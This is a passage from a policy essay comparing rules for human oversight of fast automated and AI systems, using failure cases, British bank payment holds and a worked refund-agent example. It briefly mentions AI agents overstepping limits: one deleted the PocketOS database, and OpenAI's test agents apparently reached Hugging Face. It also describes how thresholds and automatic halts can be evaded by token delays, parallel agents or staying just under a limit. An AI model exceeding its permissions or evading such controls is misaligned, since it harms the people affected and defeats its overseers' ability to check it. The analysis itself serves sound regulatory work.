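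Some people reply that the cost of supervision is a reason not to use the agent. Brad Carson, president of an advocacy group that backs the Kill Switch Act, told Nextgov that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch". The early draft of SB 833 went further and declared an intention to pass a later law banning AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure. On this view, a company that finds review too expensive should leave the work to people or simpler software rather than save money by exposing others to the risk.

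The reply is strong when the company keeps the savings and outsiders bear the losses. A firm that lets an agent pay its suppliers mostly risks its own money, but a water authority that lets an agent control a treatment plant risks the health of people who had no say. The reply is weaker when going without the agent is also dangerous, as it would be for the customers whose data was on that laptop at 3 a.m. Even then, a fixed program that disconnects any laptop sending more than a set amount of data at night may be enough, and engineers could test it much more thoroughly than an AI agent. However, an attacker who knew the limit could stay just below it.

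## Five ways to write the rule, tested on the cases

A legislator who worries that machines act too fast for people to check them could choose any of these rules:

- a speed threshold, which puts stricter duties on any system that takes more than a set number of actions a minute;
- a review-time test, which puts the same duties on any system that acts faster than a competent person can review;
- a hold on irreversible actions, which must wait for a set time or for a person's approval;
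- a quantity cap, which stops a system after a set amount of activity until someone has checked it;
- an automatic halt, which stops a system when a measured result, such as a loss or a price, crosses a limit.

To compare the five rules, suppose the threshold is ten actions a minute. Under the stricter duties, a trained person must watch the system throughout and have the authority and means to stop it. The table gives estimates of the effect each rule would have had in ten cases, and a question mark marks an answer that is open to dispute.

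| Case | Speed threshold | Review-time test | Hold on irreversible actions | Quantity cap | Automatic halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, stopped after a live face match | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Williams, arrested after a later search | No effect | No effect | Less harm (?) | No effect | No effect |
| Flash Crash | More harm (?) | More harm (?) | More harm (?) | Less harm | Less harm |
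| Knight Capital | Less harm (?) | Less harm (?) | More harm (?) | Less harm | Less harm |
| Tornado shot down by a Patriot | No effect | No effect | More harm (?) | No effect | No effect |
| Uber's car in Tempe | No effect | No effect | More harm | No effect | Less harm (?) |
| Robodebt | No effect | No effect | No effect | Less harm (?) | Less harm (?) |
| Cigna | No effect | Less harm (?) | No effect | Less harm | No effect (?) |
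| PocketOS | No effect | No effect | Less harm | No effect (?) | No effect |
| Hugging Face | No effect (?) | Less harm (?) | No effect | Less harm (?) | Less harm |

These judgements rely on hindsight, because they assume that somebody had already set a sensible limit, and a sensible limit is much easier to choose after the failure. All ten cases are failures, so the table cannot show how often each rule would have obstructed a system that was working well.

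### The disputed entries

Both speed-based rules would have covered most trading firms on the day of the Flash Crash. Supervisors required to stop anything they didn't understand might have taken even more buyers out of the market, as the firms' own pauses did. But a supervisor might also have stopped the program that was selling 75,000 contracts. At Knight, clear authority to disconnect the router could have prevented most of the loss, although the staff who would have used that authority made the fault worse while trying to fix it.

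A Cigna doctor could stay under ten denials a minute by spending just over six seconds on each, so the speed threshold would have changed little. If a competent review takes five minutes, the review-time test would have applied until the doctors slowed to that pace. Cigna might instead have appointed a supervisor who never stopped anything.

The Hugging Face entries depend on whether regulators count actions per agent or across all agents. Each of OpenAI's agents worked slowly, but together the tens of thousands in the tests must have taken far more than ten actions a minute. The review-time test would clearly have applied only if a technical command takes minutes rather than seconds to understand. Even then, a supervisor might have let the tests continue, as staff did after the June alert.

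A hold on irreversible actions would have required someone to approve Robert Williams's arrest. That would have helped only if the approver had insisted on evidence other than the face match and the line-up. Trades are hard to reverse, so the rule would have delayed every order. This would have reduced Knight's loss but also delayed other brokers' customers every day. In the Flash Crash, it would have delayed the buyers the market needed. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could be fatal to a crew facing a real missile.

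A quantity cap could have paused Robodebt after its first 1,000 letters until an independent auditor had recalculated a sample from fortnightly pay. The audit would almost certainly have exposed the error, but officials ignored similar findings for years, so the cap would have needed to keep the scheme paused until the auditor agreed to restart it. At PocketOS, a cap on the number of commands would not have prevented a single deletion, but a cap on the amount of data deleted would have. At OpenAI, a compulsory daily check might have exposed the agents before they reached Hugging Face, but staff who inspected the system on 5 July still restarted the tests too soon.

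For the car in Tempe, an automatic halt means braking when an obstacle comes too close. Volvo's emergency braking might have done this if Uber had left it on, though such a system can also brake for false alarms. Robodebt could have stopped automatically once the tribunal had overturned a set share of the debts it reviewed, if someone had tracked that share. For Cigna, whether a halt works depends on what the regulator measures. So few patients appeal that, even if one denial in ten was wrong, appeals would overturn only about 0.5% of all denials, and a halt set to trigger at 1% never would. A limit on the error rate in a random sample of denials would work better.

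### How British banks hold suspicious payments

British law on bank transfers is the most complete precedent for a hold on irreversible actions. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as their bank or selling a fake investment. Transfers through Britain's Faster Payments System often arrive in less than a second.

Before the law changed, UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, wrote in a paper for the Treasury that the criminals commonly start moving the money to other accounts within minutes or at most two hours, sometimes using bots to split it into smaller sums. Victims usually notice much later. At one large bank in 2021, they took 53 days on average to report an investment scam and almost six days to report someone impersonating the police or bank staff. Even under newer rules, sending banks have recovered only 16%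 of the value of claims that qualify for a refund, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR).

A bank normally has to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, amended regulations have let it take up to 72 more hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. If a customer orders a transfer on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds, and can then hold the payment until the end of Friday. Only business days count, so a transfer ordered on a Thursday could wait until the following Wednesday.

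The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) lets the bank use the delay only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the receiving bank, to find out whether to make the payment. The bank must release the money as soon as it is satisfied, and may not routinely wait until the fourth day. It must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and any information it needs. An unusual payment justifies questions but is not necessarily suspicious.

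The hold therefore applies only to payments that are both suspicious and irreversible, so most payers face no delay. In its paper, UK Finance reported that banks' systems flagged 400 to 2,000 of every million payments, and that staff resolved many of these alerts the same day.

### Results and costs of the payment holds

One bank was already holding payments beyond the next business day before the law clearly allowed it. It resolved 92% of its confirmed scam alerts on the same day and another 2% the next day. The new power mainly helps with the remaining cases, about 5%, which took longer. These may include some of the largest losses, because victims of investment and romance scams are hard to persuade. The figures cover only this bank, and UK Finance published them while campaigning for the longer hold.

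The national figures seem to conflict. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses to this kind of fraud at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% from 2024. Frontier Economics found that losses through Faster Payments were about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance counts scams by the date the bank closes the case, which may be years after the payment. Frontier Economics counts them by the date of the payment, but includes only those that victims reported within six months, so it misses many slow investment frauds.

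Neither figure measures the effect of the holds. On 7 October 2024, three weeks before the holds began, the PSR started requiring banks to refund most victims, which gave banks a strong financial reason to prevent fraud. Frontier Economics studied the refund rules but listed the delay legislation as outside its evaluation. The FCA (2024) suggested measuring the holds by how many delayed payments banks later completed, but it does not appear to have published any results.

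Some fraud may also have moved to international payments. The power to hold payments covers only sterling payments within the UK, and losses on international payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics could not tell how much of that rise came from criminals avoiding the new controls.

Payment delays can also harm honest payers. *Slower Payments?*, a blog post by the consultancy Consult Hyperion, warns that a pause of up to four days could seriously disrupt house purchases, where a chain of sales depends on each payment. If a bank delays a buyer's deposit and the sale falls through, the bank owes the buyer any interest and late-payment charges but not compensation for losing the house. The consumer group Which? supported the power to delay payments but asked banks not to impede legitimate ones. Frontier Economics found that banks' stronger fraud controls had added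 some friction, mainly for riskier payments, but it found limited evidence of serious wider harm.

A delay also gives the victim time to think, but this may not be enough. UK Finance describes a 76-year-old customer who lost £262,000 in a bitcoin scam. Her bank blocked her account several times, and the police came to her branch, but she kept insisting that the payments were genuine. A delay helped another customer because it brought in people he trusted. He changed his mind after an officer visited his home twice, arranging the second visit for a day when his son would be there.

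### The best case for a speed threshold

A regulator can enforce a speed threshold by checking timestamped logs. If the threshold is ten actions a minute and the system took 14, the rule applies, and expert witnesses have little to dispute. A company can also find out before launch which duties it will have. A review-time test is much less predictable, because two experts may disagree about whether a competent person needs 30 seconds or five minutes to do the review.

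Kaplow (1992) analyses this trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards*. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, is settled before people act. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards much of what the standard requires. Rules typically take more effort to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out what it requires.

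Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and each company spends $1,000 checking whether it applies. A standard costs $200,000 to write, but each company spends $10,000 on legal advice. With 100 companies, the rule costs $2.1 million in total and the standard $1.2 million. With 1,000 companies, the rule costs $3 million and the standard $10.2 million. This favours a rule for AI agents, which a great many companies use.

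The calculation leaves out the mistakes a rule can make, which are covering harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct. A speed threshold makes both. It would require a supervisor for a program that renames 500 holiday photographs in a minute but not for an agent that deletes one database.

Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A regulator could therefore turn the review-time test into a detailed rule by publishing a schedule, with perhaps 30 seconds for an email, three minutes for a payment and an hour for a benefit debt. This would keep much of the threshold's predictability and match the time reviewers need more closely. But somebody would have to measure those times and update them as better displays made review quicker.

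British payment law combines a rule, the limit of four business days, with a standard, "reasonable grounds to suspect". The FCA's draft guidance included a list of warning signs, but most of the respondents who commented on it wanted it changed or removed. They said that fraud changes too quickly for a list, and that banks might delay any payment that matched it. The FCA removed the list, although other respondents wanted to keep it to protect legitimate payments from arbitrary delays.

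### Avoidance, parallel agents, defence and slow systems

A company could escape a threshold by adding a token delay. An agent that waits 6.1 seconds between actions stays just below ten a minute and can still take more than 14,000 actions a day without anyone reviewing them. An anti-avoidance clause could count a delay only if, during it, a competent person has the information to judge the action and the power to stop it. Recital 17 of the AI Act already has a simpler version for face matching, which rules out using minor delays to avoid the rules. Such a clause brings back some of the uncertainty of a standard, but mainly for companies that operate close to the limit.

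A company could also run many slow agents at once. If 100 agents each take nine actions a minute, they take 900 in total, but none crosses the threshold. Lawmakers can address this by applying the threshold to the combined actions of all the agents that one operator controls, including through subsidiaries, much as the EU adds up a firm's messages in its test for high-frequency trading. This doesn't help when the agents belong to hundreds of independent companies, because only a regulator or a market operator could measure the total.

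Defenders have a better reason to object, because missiles and hackers won't slow down to allow for human review. Testing, logging and supervision need not slow a defensive system, but requiring prior approval may make it useless. The law could exempt defenders from prior approval if waiting would cause serious harm to people or property and an accountable person has already set limits on what the system may do. Disruption to the AI system's own operation, which California's SB 833 would have accepted as a reason, should not qualify.

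The hardest objection to answer is that a speed threshold misses slow systems that do harm. Robodebt sent about two letters a minute, PocketOS lost its database to one command, and Robert Williams's arrest followed a single search. A defender of the threshold can reply that it need not be the only rule. EU trading law, for instance, imposes duties on every trading algorithm and uses speed only to add more. But a defender who makes this reply concedes that speed does not identify the systems most likely to do harm. A company whose system falls below the threshold might also wrongly assume that the system is safe.

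### An agent that handles refunds

The three rules that do not depend on speed can work together. Suppose an online shop sells $2 million of goods over a ten-hour day, and its AI agent approves 2,000 refunds averaging $40, or 4% of sales. At 3.3 refunds a minute, the agent would be below the speed threshold. Checking every refund for one minute would take more than 33 hours a day, so the shop sets these limits:

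| Rule | Limit | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on irreversible actions | Every refund waits two hours before payment; a person must approve any above $200 | 20 approvals at 3 minutes each: 1 hour |
| Quantity cap | After 250 refunds, the agent stops until a person has checked 20 of them at random | 8 checks of 20 minutes: 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Automatic halt | The agent stops if the past hour's refunds exceed 8% of sales | None unless it triggers |

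One employee can do this in less than four hours. The customers lose little, because card refunds often take days anyway.

If a misplaced decimal point turns a $40 refund into $400, the refund needs approval, and the employee can catch the mistake on the first refund. If a fault makes the agent issue every refund twice, each payment looks normal, but the agent now issues 400 an hour and reaches the cap in about 38 minutes. The check takes another 20 minutes and reveals the duplicates. Even the first payment is held for another hour, so no money has left the shop, and the employee cancels the duplicates.

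The hold works here because it lasts longer than it takes to reach the cap and then carry out the check, which is at most 95 minutes in normal trading. At night, when perhaps ten requests arrive an hour, the agent would need more than a day to reach 250, so the shop should hold overnight refunds until someone checks them in the morning.

The automatic halt is for errors that a reviewer cannot see in individual refunds. Suppose a fraud ring sends 300 extra requests an hour with convincing fake receipts. Reviewers find nothing wrong in the random check, but within an hour the agent's approvals pass 8% of sales and the agent stops, with about 220 fake refunds, worth $8,800, still on hold. Staff must then handle genuine requests themselves while they investigate, because otherwise the fraud will have stopped refunds for everyone.

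Rare mistakes may go unnoticed for longer. If one refund in 100 is wrong, a check of 20 refunds has an 18% chance of including a wrong one, and the day's eight checks have about an 80% chance. The mistakes cost $800 a day until someone finds them, a loss that a shop of this size can probably accept.

A fraud ring that knew the hourly limit could do more damage by keeping total refunds just below 8% of sales, which would earn it nearly $8,000 an hour. A second limit of 5% of a full day's expected sales would stop the agent after a little over six hours. By then the shop would have paid out about $34,000, with another $16,000 still on hold. To prevent this loss, the shop would have to compare each receipt with its own sales records before the agent approves a refund, which software can do in milliseconds.
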